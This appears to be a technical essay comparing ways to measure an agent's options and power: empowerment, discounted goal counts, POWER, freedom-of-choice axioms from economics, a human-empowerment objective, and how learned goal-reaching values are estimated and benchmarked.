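With the board, the person can flip any of seven switches or wait at each step. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits, but the person can't reach any room. With the room buttons, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. This gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits, and the person can reach every goal. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would therefore provide the board, and adding switches or steps would increase the board's advantage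 without limit.

Averaging over goals avoids this mistake only if the goals are the right ones. If we count only the rooms, the board scores zero. If every arrangement of the switches is a state and every state is a goal, the person can reach 128 arrangements. With no limit on the number of steps, C is then 1.9⁷, or about 89, compared with 4.6 for the room buttons.

The paper gives a second example in which information is a poor measure of success. Suppose someone swaps the wires in the two-goal problem, so that pursuing each goal produces the other. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits about the goal, but the success rate of the person pursuing the goals falls from 0.9 to zero. Neither empowerment nor H would change, because both are calculated using the best policy for the new wiring, whether or not that person knows about the swap.

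### From information to reward

Salge and colleagues describe the hypothesis that seeking empowerment produces behaviour useful for many goals. They note a clear exception when the goal state has low empowerment, because an agent seeking empowerment will not go there. In the fork, it would never choose the cell, even if its designers wanted it there.

Ji and colleagues prove a partial version of the hypothesis. They give each state an independent, normally distributed reward with mean zero and, in the simplest case, a variance equal to the number of states. The agent sees the rewards and then picks the best of its skills. Let J be the resulting average reward, weighted by visit shares. If the skills carry I nats of information to the final state, then

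J ≥ I/(c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

so J is at least about half of I. If the agent can choose among all policies, J equals γ times POWER for this distribution of rewards, because the current state's reward is zero on average. Empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum of POWER. At the hub, I is 0.99 nats and the guaranteed minimum for J is 0.49, while the actual value is 1.87. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the bound became tighter as actions became more reliable and looser as the number of targets grew.

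The bound does not imply that the state with more empowerment has the higher J. Ji and colleagues argue this with almost the same two problems as above, except that each of the three uncertain targets has a 23/30 chance of a hit. By their definitions, J is 0.80 for the two certain targets and 0.95 for the three uncertain ones. But this example depends on their setting the variance of the rewards to the number of targets, which makes the rewards more spread out in the problem with three. With the same variance in both problems, J is slightly higher for the two certain targets, at 0.564 standard deviations compared with 0.550.

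The other failures do not depend on this choice. The first occurs when rewards vary unevenly between states. Suppose the hub's three rooms always have the same reward. The agent can still choose among them and has 1.43 bits, but choosing a different room does not change its reward. Ji and colleagues prove that the information can be arbitrarily large while J is zero. In their general bound, the guaranteed reward shrinks as the variance of the rewards decreases in the direction where they vary least.

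The second failure occurs in continuous spaces. Suppose a robot can touch any of 1,024 points, all within a millimetre of the same spot. Its empowerment is 0.9 × log₂ 1,024 = 9 bits. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, choosing one point over another can gain at most 0.0018. With infinitely many points in the same area, empowerment would be infinite, but the gain would still be at most 0.0018. C has this problem too, because it would count every point as a separate state.

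Jung and colleagues deal with a related problem in deterministic continuous systems, where almost every sequence of actions leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is at its maximum nearly everywhere. They add a small amount of random noise, which acts as a limit on the precision of the agent's sensors or actions, but the modeler still has to choose how much noise to add.

### Goal-reaching as a form of empowerment

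Methods that train agents to acquire many skills often maximize the information between a skill's label and the final state, usually with a second learned model, a decoder, that guesses the label from the state. Choi, Sharma and colleagues connected this approach with goal-reaching in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2021). According to *Goal Revelation*, they showed that learning to reach goals is a special case of a variational form of empowerment. "Variational" means that the method maximizes a lower bound on the information, not the information itself.

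For single-state goals, we can derive a version of this connection. Let the label be a goal G, drawn at random from all n states, and let S be the final state. For any decoder that assigns probability q(g|s) to goal g after seeing state s,

I(G;S) ≥ log₂ n + (average of log₂ q(G|S)).

Suppose the decoder assigns probability 1 − ε to the goal being the observed state S and divides ε equally among the other n − 1 states. The average on the right is then a constant plus a multiple of the probability that S = G. As long as the decoder assigns S a higher probability than any other state, the agent maximizes the bound by spending as much discounted time as possible in its goal. This is the same as learning from an indicator reward given at every step the agent is in its goal.

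The best average probability of success is Z(s)/n. If we set ε to 1 − Z(s)/n, the bound equals the lower bound we obtained from Fano's inequality. The remaining gap to Emp(s) comes from the fixed decoder and the fixed distribution of goals. At the hub, this decoder gives 0.35 bits with all six states as goals and 1.02 bits with only the three rooms. A better decoder would give the full 1.43 bits by assigning probability one third to each room if the agent is still at the hub, and probability one to the room the agent is in otherwise.

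## Counting options and deciding which ones differ

A count of reachable states depends on how finely we divide the world into states. Economists had the same problem measuring freedom of choice. They compare opportunity sets, or menus, from which a person picks one option. Menus involve no chance or delay, so it is easier to see which assumptions lead to counting and which of those assumptions we might reject.

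### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, impose three axioms on a ranking of menus:

- No choice: all menus with a single option give the same amount of freedom.
- Monotonicity: a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus does not change their order.

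These axioms imply that menus must be ranked by how many options they contain. The menus {a} and {c} tie because neither offers a choice, so by independence, adding b to each gives a tie between {a, b} and {b, c}. The menus {b} and {d} also tie, so adding c to each gives a tie between {b, c} and {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}. Exchanging options one at a time like this shows that any two menus of the same size tie. For menus of different sizes, {a, b} beats {a}, so {a, b, c} beats {a, c}. Since menus of the same size tie, every menu of three beats every menu of two. The same steps work for larger menus.

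Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle". Van Hees (2004) writes in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility result, showing that at least one of the axioms had to be rejected.

The simplest menu in a decision problem is a state from which the agent can step into any of k dead ends. For this menu, C is 1 + γk and the visit-share total Z is (1 − γ) + γk. For a fixed γ, both depend only on k, so they rank these menus by the number of dead ends.

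### Situations without a choice

Z satisfies the no-choice axiom because it equals 1 whenever the agent's choices make no difference. C violates the axiom because it varies between states where the agent has no choice. At γ = 0.9, C is 1 in a dead end, 1.9 one forced step before a dead end, and higher still at the start of the forced corridor.

POWER also satisfies the axiom if every state has the same expected reward. An agent without a choice then gets that expected reward, 0.5 for uniformly distributed rewards, at every step.

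Z can also count options that take time. Suppose the agent chooses among k futures that have no states in common and cannot change course afterwards. The visit shares within each future add up to γ, so Z is again (1 − γ) + γk, however many states each future contains. If the futures meet, Z is lower, and the sooner they meet, the lower it is. With γ = 0.9, two hallways that lead to the same room give Z = 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.09, compared with 1.9 if they lead to different rooms. Z still counts two rooms as different even if they differ only in the colour of the carpet.

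### Uncertainty about future tastes

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers a person who chooses a menu now and an option from it later. The person has a preference for flexibility if they always find a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. They may even strictly prefer the union of two menus to either menu alone. Someone who already knew what they would want would have no reason to do so, because their favourite option would be in one of the two menus.

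Kreps proves that such a person behaves as if uncertain about their future tastes. The proof needs one further condition, which is that if adding some options makes no difference to a menu, it still makes no difference once the menu has grown. The value of a menu M can then take the form

V(M) = Σ_i max over x in M of u_i(x),

where u_i(x) is the value of option x under taste i.

Suppose there are three rooms, a, b and c, and two possible tastes. The rooms are worth 1, 0.8 and 0 under the first taste, and 0, 0.8 and 1 under the second. A menu's value is the sum of its best room's value under each taste. The menu {a} is worth 1 and {b} is worth 1.6, so b is the best single room. But {a, c} is worth 2, and adding b doesn't increase that, because the menu already contains the best room under each taste.

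Counting the options in a menu is a special case of V(M). Suppose each taste values one option at 1 and all others at 0. The best option in the menu is then worth 1 if the menu contains that taste's favourite and 0 otherwise, so V(M) is the number of options in M.

Average optimal value has the same form, with policies as the options and reward functions as the tastes. We take the value of the best policy for each reward function, then average over reward functions instead of adding. C and Z are also sums of this kind, so choosing between these measures means choosing a set of tastes. For C, a policy's value under the taste for goal g is the expected value of γ^T, and for Z it is the policy's visit share in g.

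Different tastes can produce the same ranking of menus, so a person's tastes cannot be inferred from the ranking alone. Single-state goals and independent uniform rewards both rank hubs by their number of rooms. They differ only when the menu is uncertain, as in the earlier choice between a sure three rooms and an even gamble on one or six. Nehring (1999) studies such choices in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*. He uses an axiom that expresses a preference for "more opportunities in expectation" to characterize people who maximize the expected value of their best available option. In the choice between hubs, the sure hub is better for people who want one of its three rooms, while the gamble is better for people who want a room that only the six-room hub has. A preference for more opportunities therefore does not determine the choice without weights for the different tastes.

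### Walking home or hopping home

Kreps's sum can give different values to two menus with one option each, which the no-choice axiom forbids. Amartya Sen objected to the axiom because it treats all such menus as equal. He compared someone who may only walk home normally with someone who may only hop home on one leg. Both have one option, but it seems absurd to say that they are equally free.

The objection also applies to Z and C, because three rooms nobody would want to enter add as much to either total as three comfortable ones.

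Van Hees replies that preferences matter for how valuable a person's freedom is, but not for how much freedom the person has. On this view, a count can correctly measure the amount of freedom, and someone has to judge its value separately. This position is consistent, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to use the count as a reward, because an agent should pursue what is valuable and the count measures only the amount.

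Jones and Sugden showed that the no-choice axiom is incompatible with counting an added option only if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else on the menu. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to a menu that contains only hopping then increases freedom, while adding hopping to a menu that contains only walking leaves freedom unchanged. Both additions produce the same menu, so walking alone must give more freedom than hopping alone, which contradicts the no-choice axiom.

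### A blue car and a red car

Pattanaik and Xu themselves had doubts about the independence axiom. In their example, the no-choice axiom makes travelling by train alone tie with travelling by blue car alone. If we add a red car to both menus, independence requires another tie. But a person who can take a train or a red car seems to have more freedom of choice than a person who can take a red car or a blue car.

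Van Hees discusses several repairs. Rosenbaum's proposal ranks menus by the greatest distance between any two of their options. By this measure, a country that permits only the two extreme opinions on a left-right political scale has as much freedom of speech as one that permits every opinion. A later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu sorts similar options into groups and counts the groups. This solves the problem of the cars, but it ignores how different the groups are, so a blue train and a red bus give as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

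Van Hees tries to make independence depend on distance, where the distance from a menu to an option is the distance from the menu's nearest member to that option. If two menus tie and we add the same option to both, the menu farther from the new option should then rank higher. If one menu already ranks higher and is at least as far from the new option as the other, it should still rank higher after the addition.

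These rules contradict each other even in a simple case. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks.

1. The menus {1} and {4} tie. We add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks away from {1} but only one week away from {4}, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}. Next we add the two-week holiday, which is one week away from both menus. So {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
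2. We start again from {1} and {4}, but add the two-week holiday first. Now {2, 4} beats {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is one week away from both of these menus, so {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

Van Hees finds a similar contradiction if we use the distance from the farthest member instead. In both cases, the rule depends on only one member of the menu.

Nehring and Puppe's theory of diversity, which van Hees singles out as an important contribution, uses attributes instead. Each attribute has a weight, and a menu's value is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. In the travel example, we could give a weight of 0.9 to "goes by rail", 0.9 to "is a car" and 0.1 to each particular vehicle. Each vehicle alone is then worth 1. The train and the red car are worth 2 together, while the two cars are worth 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1 because the attribute they share is counted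 only once.

We can also calculate the weights from the values of menus. The weight that the cars share is the sum of their separate values minus their joint value, which is 1 + 1 − 1.1 = 0.9. Nehring uses a general version of this calculation, called Möbius inversion, in a simple proof of Kreps's theorem. An attribute is a taste that values every option with the attribute at 1 and every other option at 0. The closely related paper *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* uses this kind of sum over attributes to describe effective freedom of choice.

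Attributes also give a consistent ranking of the holidays. Suppose "lasts at most one week" and "lasts more than one week" each have weight 1, and likewise for two weeks and three weeks. If we also give each particular holiday a weight of 0.5, a menu's value is

3 + (longest holiday − shortest holiday) + 0.5 × (number of holidays).

The menus {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} now tie at 6.5. Adding the two-week holiday raises the value of {1, 3} by only 0.5, because it falls between the existing options, but raises the value of {3, 4} by 1.5, because it also extends the range. The two extremes alone, {1, 4}, have a value of 7, and adding both intermediate options raises it to 8.

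These weights are one choice among many, and some philosophers would not use them at all. Van Hees mentions Ian Carter, who denies that diversity affects how much freedom a person has. But even a plain count requires deciding what counts as one option.

### Light switches in the cell

Suppose the fork's sealed cell contains k light switches, and at each step the agent can flip one switch or do nothing. Each pattern of lights is a separate state, so the cell now consists of 2^k states. A pattern that differs from the current one in j switches is j steps away and contributes γ^j. For each switch, we can either leave it alone, which contributes a factor of 1, or flip it, which contributes a factor of γ. Adding up all the combinations gives

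C = (1 + γ)^k.

| Place in the fork, at γ = 0.9 | C |
|---|---|
| Cell without switches | 1 |
| Cell with one switch | 1.9 |
| Cell with two switches | 3.61 |
| Hub with three rooms | 3.7 |
| Cell with three switches | 6.86 |

An agent rewarded for C at its next state would therefore go left into a cell with three switches that it can never leave. Rewarding Z instead would not change this, because the agent can hold every pattern, so Z equals C. The cell also scores higher on n·POWER, 7.51 to 3. The toggle board had the same problem, giving a person many bits of empowerment but no way into any of the rooms.

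One remedy is to weight the goals:

weighted count = Σ_g w(g) × H(s,g).

If each of the eight patterns has a weight of 1/8, the cell's total falls to 6.86/8 = 0.86. This is slightly less than its total of 1 without switches, because the agent needs time to reach the other patterns.

Another remedy treats the eight patterns as a single goal, "be in the cell". An agent in the cell has already reached this goal, so the cell's total is exactly 1. The hub's total is 3.7 under both remedies.

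We could also use attributes, as with the cars, and give a weight of 0.9 to being in the cell and 0.1 to each pattern. The cell with three switches then scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 6.86 = 1.59, so the lights count for a little. But with six switches it scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 47.05 = 5.6 and beats the hub again, so the weight on each pattern has to shrink as the number of patterns grows.

All of these remedies require someone to decide how much the lights matter. The lights usually don't matter, but if people outside can see the cell's window, a prisoner could use the switches to call for help. Treating all light patterns as one goal would then hide a very important ability. The transition probabilities inside the cell are the same whether or not anyone can see the window, so they are not enough to determine how much the lights matter.

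Counting every possible set of states as a goal avoids having to pick the right sets, but it still gives the cell a higher average value than the hub. The value of a set is γ to the power of the distance to its nearest member. For the cell with three switches, half of all sets contain the current pattern, and most of the others contain a pattern one step away. The average value over all sets is about 0.94 for the cell and 0.89 for the hub. The gap is much smaller, but it remains because a set chosen at random is likely to include some pattern of lights.

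### Equal weights

Giving all goals equal weight favors places that are divided into more states. In the original fork, a goal chosen at random is in the cell with probability 1/6. With three switches, the fork has 13 states and this probability rises to 8/13, although the rooms and the agent's way to them are the same.

The orbit comparison, which counts how many permuted reward functions favour each side, has the same weakness. For rewards in a single state, the hub has more POWER than the original cell in three cases and less in one. With three switches in the cell, the hub has more POWER in three cases and less in eight. Thorstad deliberately used this effect in Dreamland, the large network of harmless states.

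Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. Without prior information, they would expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in the environments their theorems cover. But they add that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. It is unclear how much this helps, because they also think it may be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

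Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, face the same question for people's goals. They want an AI system to preserve people's power without having to know what those people want. They warn that a list of possible goals can distort the measure if some goals have many more variations than others or are much broader, and that whoever writes the list could manipulate the result.

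They suggest two other sources for the goals, one of which is what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have. This replaces an explicit list with whatever distinctions the training data contain.

The other is to let the state space determine the goals. If the possible futures branch like a tree and never rejoin, every state can be a goal, as in C. If they do rejoin, Heitzig and Potham's formula counts each possible continuation as a goal, instead of each state. This makes the light switches a bigger problem. Suppose a person flips one of three switches at each of three steps. There are eight patterns of lights but 27 three-step sequences of flips, and each sequence counts separately.

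Heitzig and Potham also mention that the system could learn a probability for each goal and weight the goals by it. The more it relied on what it had learned, the more it would act as an assistant that serves people's actual goals instead of keeping their options open.

### Reliable goals

The other question is how to combine the goals once we have a list. Let q_g be a person's attainment chance for goal g, the discounted probability that the person reaches it. Heitzig and Potham write this as C, but it refers to a single goal and is closer to H(s,g). Unlike H, it depends on a model of how the person behaves, so it may be lower than the best policy would achieve.

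They require the person's power to satisfy seven axioms:

- Neutrality: only the attainment chances matter, not which goal has which chance.
- Monotonicity: power increases continuously with every attainment chance.
- Independence: a goal with the same chance in two states does not affect how those states compare.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal with a chance of zero changes nothing.
- Reliability: moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
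- Delay: multiplying all chances by the same discount does not change how states compare.
- Composition: for two situations that do not affect each other, the person's power is the sum of the power in each.

The only measure that satisfies all seven, apart from the choice of unit, is

power = log₂ Σ_g q_g^ζ, with ζ > 1.

The axioms about neutrality, monotonicity, independence and unreachable goals imply that the measure is a sum of f(q_g) over all goals, for some increasing function f with f(0) = 0, or an increasing function of that sum. The delay axiom then makes f a power of q. Logarithms and negative powers also preserve the order under discounting, but are undefined when a chance is zero. In the composition axiom, a goal is a pair of goals, one from each situation, and their chances multiply. The sum over all pairs is therefore the product of the two sums, and taking the logarithm turns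 this product into a sum.

The reliability axiom rules out ζ = 1. Suppose a person's chances of reaching two goals change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2. The axiom requires the measure to increase, but with ζ = 1 the sum stays at 1. With ζ = 2, the sum of squares rises from 0.52 to 0.68. In general, f must gain more from an increase at a high chance than it loses from an equal decrease at a low one, so f must get steeper as the chance rises. For a power of q, this means ζ > 1.

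In the earlier choice between two certain targets and three uncertain ones, this changes the ranking. Each of the three uncertain targets has an attainment chance of 0.75:

| | Two certain targets | Three uncertain targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (ζ = 1) | 2 | 2.25 |
| Sum of squares (ζ = 2) | 2 | 1.69 |
| Power in bits (ζ = 2) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Empowerment in bits | 1 | 0.52 |

The two certain targets rank higher for any ζ above about 1.41.

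To motivate reliability, Heitzig and Potham say that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes should have more power than one who can choose only between two coin tosses. This is reasonable, but the plain sum already gives that ranking, with 2 for the certain outcomes and 1 for the coin tosses, so the example does not support an axiom as strong as reliability.

Reliability also conflicts with the no-choice axiom. Suppose a coin toss that the person cannot influence decides between two goals. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the person's power is −1 bit. If one of the goals is certain to happen whatever the person does, the sum is 1 and the power is 0. The person has no choice in either case, but the scores differ unless ζ = 1.

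Heitzig and Potham accept this difference and use it to argue for ζ = 2. If a person can choose freely among k outcomes, their power is log₂ k. If pure chance selects the outcome, their power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham interpret the second case as one in which nature has all the power, and suggest that the person's power should then be as far below zero as it is above zero in the first case, which requires ζ = 2. This argument depends on the idea that nature's power should count against a person's, and someone who accepts the no-choice axiom has no reason to agree with that.

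In a deterministic world, if the goals are single states and the person always takes the shortest route, ζ only changes the discount factor. Each q_g is γ^d, so q_g^ζ = (γ^ζ)^d and the sum is the ordinary discounted count with a discount factor of γ^ζ. For γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the sum is C at a discount factor of 0.81, so the hub scores 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43, or 1.78 bits. The exponent penalizes slow goals as well as risky ones because an attainment chance reflects both delay and risk.

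### When more options are worse

Because attainment chances depend on how people actually behave, an extra option can reduce a person's power. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses among k options and sometimes picks the wrong one. The option they want is e^β times as likely as any other single option, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 2, this factor is about 7.4:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Plain sum | Sum of squares |
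|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 2.36 | 1.86 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 3.58 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 5.60 | 1.57 |

The plain sum keeps rising with the number of options but never exceeds 7.4. The sum of squares is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is between six and seven here. An AI system that maximizes the sum of squares would offer the person about that many options, whereas one that maximizes empowerment would offer as many as possible.

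Kreps's preference for flexibility fails for this person, because a larger menu also contains more options they could pick by mistake. C, Z and POWER assume the agent follows the best policy for every goal, so giving it another action can never lower them.

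## Computing the average from learned goal-reaching values

We could work out every goal-reaching value in the fork by hand. A program can compute the values exactly in a larger world if we know its transition probabilities. If the world is too large for that, or we don't know its probabilities, an agent has to learn approximate values from experience, and the errors in those values carry over into the average over goals.

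### Exact computation

In a deterministic world, a breadth-first search from s finds the distances to all goals at once. It lists the states one step away, then the new states one step from those, and continues until it finds no more. Summing γ^d over all the states it finds gives C(s). In a world of 10,000 states with four actions each, one search follows at most 40,000 transitions, and searching from every state follows at most 400 million.

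If outcomes are random, value iteration computes H for one goal at a time. We set the goal's value to 1 and all others to 0, then sweep repeatedly through the other states, applying the same rule as in the fork. After k sweeps, the values account for every arrival at the goal within k steps. Later arrivals can add at most γ^(k+1), so getting the error below 0.01 takes 43 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 458 sweeps at γ = 0.99.

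Suppose each of the four actions has three possible results. One sweep then takes 120,000 multiplications, one goal takes about 5 million at γ = 0.9, and all 10,000 goals take about 50 billion. Computing A for a single state also takes about 50 billion, because each run covers all starting states but only one goal.

Both methods have to go through every state. A board with 50 switches has about 10¹⁵ patterns, and a robot's joint angles can take infinitely many values, so neither method works there.

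### One network for all goals

A universal value function approximator, introduced in 2015, is a single neural network that estimates the goal-reaching value V(s,g) from a state s and a goal g. It generalizes from similar state-goal pairs, so it can also estimate values for pairs that never occurred together in training. Krakovna and colleagues used one to estimate their future-task reward.

The training data are recorded trajectories, and the agent need not have reached the goals it was pursuing. If it set out for room b in the fork and ended up in room a, the trajectory is still a successful example of reaching a, and of getting from the start to the hub. Treating the states an agent reached as if they had been its goals is called hindsight relabelling. A trajectory of 100 steps that never repeats a state contains 5,050 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair can serve as a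 start and a goal. These pairs contain only successes, so many methods also draw goals at random from the rest of the data.

Temporal-difference methods are one of several ways to turn such pairs into values. They update V(s,g) toward γ times the estimated value of the next state, much as value iteration does, but only for recorded transitions.

Contrastive methods train the network as a classifier. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which the network receives a state, an action and a second state. The second state comes either from the same trajectory, after a geometrically distributed delay, or from a random point in the data. The network learns to give high scores to states that came later in the same trajectory.

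Quasimetric methods use networks whose output distances always obey the triangle inequality. Quasimetric RL, a method from 2023, maximizes the average distance between states while keeping the distance across every recorded transition at or below one step (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026, *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*). In the fork, the distances from the start to the hub and from the hub to room a can each be at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the start to a can be at most 2, and the objective pushes it up to exactly 2. For a pair with no route between them, such as the cell and the hub, the distance has no upper limit, so the value γ^d can fall toward zero.

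### How well learned values work over long distances

OGBench is a common benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), it tests, among other abilities, reasoning over long horizons and joining pieces of different trajectories. Scores are success rates, averaged over episodes and goals. Yamada and colleagues tested nine methods in its mazes. The table gives success rates in percent for four of them, with an ant-like robot and with a humanoid robot whose training data require more joining of short segments:

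| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large | Ant, giant | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large | Humanoid, giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive RL | 76 | 58 | 5 | 57 | 6 | 0 |
| Quasimetric RL | 83 | 65 | 0 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| GAS (joins segments using a graph) | 96 | 92 | 47 | 98 | 82 | 83 |
| ReQRL (Yamada and colleagues) | 94 | 95 | 77 | 97 | 89 | 79 |

ReQRL is a quasimetric method that also estimates where the walls are and which changes of position the agent can achieve in several steps. For example, a car can't move directly sideways, but it can end up to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. In a giant maze with a simulated car, ReQRL reached 60% of the goals and GAS reached 40%. ReQRL's agents also steer toward intermediate waypoints, so the learned distances alone don't explain its success.

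*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* presents a method called DCRL, which repeatedly splits a recorded segment at its midpoint until single steps remain. It learns the values of short pieces first, then multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. A segment of 1,024 steps needs ten levels of multiplication, compared with a chain of 1,023 updates for a method that works back one step at a time. On five long-horizon tasks, DCRL succeeded in 64% of attempts on average, compared with 55% for the best earlier method, 17% for contrastive RL and 1% for Quasimetric RL. When DCRL learned long segments before short ones, its success in a giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%.

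DCRL assumes a deterministic world, because the expected value of a product is generally not the product of the expected values. In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose TMD, a method for random worlds. It starts from contrastive learning and adds two conditions on the distances. The first is that the distance from a state to the same state paired with any action is zero. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the state to a goal is then no greater than the distance after any action, including the best one. The second is that the value after an action equals γ times the expected value of the next state. They prove that these conditions lead to the optimal distances if the data cover all states and actions.

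In an ant maze with random teleporters, TMD succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 20% for contrastive RL and 2% for Quasimetric RL. In a similar maze with a simple point robot, TMD succeeded in 29% of attempts, compared with 44% for GCIVL, a temporal-difference method.

An agent can have a high success rate even if its values are inaccurate, because it only needs to rank its actions correctly. It would choose the same actions if all its values were half as large as they should be, but A depends on the size of the values. *Recursive Value Learning* checks accuracy directly by comparing learned and exact values in a small artificial problem with horizons from 256 to 2,048 steps. DCRL's errors stayed fairly flat as the horizon grew, while those of two competing methods increased rapidly.

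Errors about distant goals affect A more when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, a goal 1,000 steps away has a value of 0.00004, so A changes very little if the network wrongly treats that goal as unreachable. At γ = 0.999, the same goal has a value of 0.37.

### Sampling goals

With a trained network, we don't need to evaluate every goal. We draw m goals at random, with equal probability for every state, and average V(s,g) over them:

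A(s) ≈ (1/m) × (V(s,g₁) + V(s,g₂) + … + V(s,g_m)).

Values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which occurs if half of them are 0 and half are 1. The standard error of the estimate is therefore at most 0.5/√m, or 0.025 with m = 400 goals. This bound does not depend on the number of states, but in a world of 10,000 states, an error of 0.025 in A means an error of 250 states in C.

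The bound is tighter when A is close to 0 or 1, because the standard deviation is at most √(A(1 − A)). For a state with A = 0.01, sampling 400 goals gives a standard error of at most 0.005. But this state's C is only 100, and an error of 0.005 corresponds to 50 states, so the estimate could easily be off by half.

We can compare two states much more precisely if we use the same sample of goals for both. Suppose the agent can move between the states in one step in either direction. Their values for any goal then differ by at most 1 − γ, because the agent can always go to the other state first. With 400 shared goals and γ = 0.9, the standard error of the difference is therefore at most 0.1/√400 = 0.005. With a separate sample of 400 goals for each state, it could be as high as 0.035.

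Sampling also helps with exact computation. Running value iteration for 400 of the 10,000 goals takes 4% of the work and estimates A for every state from the same goals.

### Errors that remain after averaging

Averaging over more goals reduces the sampling error, but not errors that shift the estimates for most goals in the same direction. One such error comes from taking the maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true value of 0.5, and the network's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The larger estimate is 0.6 with probability 3/4, so it averages 0.55. With ten actions, the largest estimate averages almost 0.6. The agent would therefore appear to have more options in a room with ten buttons that all do the same thing than in a room with one button. Repeated updates can spread this overestimate to other states and amplify it.

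DCRL avoids this problem within a trajectory by always splitting at the midpoint instead of searching for the split with the highest value. Replacing this rule with a maximum lowered average success on ten tasks from 68% to 62%.

Learning only from recorded routes causes the opposite error, making values too low, because recorded routes are often longer than necessary. *Recursive Value Learning* proves that the extra length of a whole route is at least the sum of the extra lengths of its parts, so the values of distant goals tend to be underestimated more. If every stretch that could take 10 steps took 12 in the data, then at γ = 0.99 a goal 10 steps away would have a value of 0.886 instead of 0.904, and a goal 50 steps away would have a value of 0.547 instead of 0.605. The learned A would then be too low mainly for states whose options are far away.

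Contrastive learning has this problem too. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning recovers the distances of the policy that produced the data, not the optimal ones. To find shorter routes, a method has to combine parts of different trajectories. DCRL has a separate training objective for combining them, and its success on the ten tasks fell from 68% to 45% when that objective was removed.

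Drawing goals from the recorded data causes a third error because it weights each goal by how often the agent visited it. As in the light-switch example, these weights can determine the ranking. Suppose the data for the fork consist of trajectories of ten states each. Half go left and remain in the cell, and half go right and spend eight of their ten states in a room. The cell then makes up 45% of the recorded states, the hub 5% and the rooms 40%. These weights rank the cell above the hub, with averages of 0.45 and 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.41, although the correct values of A are 0.167 for the cell and 0.617 for the hub. Dividing each goal's weight by its frequency corrects this if we can estimate the frequencies, but it cannot restore states that never occur in the data.

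The network may also estimate the values of an imperfect policy. If these estimates are accurate, they can't exceed H, which uses the best policy for each goal, so their average is a lower bound on A. We can also obtain a lower bound without using the network's estimates, by starting the agent in s, letting it pursue m random goals and averaging γ^T over the attempts. The sampling error is again at most 0.5/√m, but each attempt has to begin in s, which usually requires a simulator. The bound can also be much too low. In the giant mazes of the table, distant goals would add almost nothing to the average for an agent trained with Quasimetric RL, even though routes to them exist.

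### The part of the value that does not depend on the goal

The average has a simple interpretation within the full table of values. Statisticians often split a two-way table into four parts:

V(s,g) = overall mean + state effect + goal effect + interaction.

The overall mean is the average of V(s,g) over all states and goals. The state effect is A(s) minus the overall mean, and the goal effect is the average of V(s,g) over all starting states minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of V(s,g) after subtracting these three terms, and it averages to zero for each state and for each goal. The overall mean and the state effect add up to A(s), so A(s) is the part of V(s,g) that does not depend on the goal.

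In the fork at γ = 0.9, the 36 values add up to 12.93, so the overall mean is 0.359. The state effect is 0.167 − 0.359 = −0.19 for the cell and 0.617 − 0.359 = 0.26 for the hub. The other parts depend on the goal:

| Goal | Goal effect | Value from L | Interaction at L | Value from R | Interaction at R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.42 |
| L | −0.04 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.57 |
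| R | −0.04 | 0 | −0.12 | 1 | 0.43 |
| a, b or c | 0.09 | 0 | −0.26 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

When the goal is room a, the four parts at the hub are 0.36 + 0.26 + 0.09 + 0.19 = 0.90. When the goal is the cell, the interaction reverses the order of the two states, even though the hub has a higher state effect. Over the whole table, state effects account for 39% of the variance, goal effects for 5% and interactions for 56%. A alone therefore explains less than half of the variance in how well the agent can reach particular goals.

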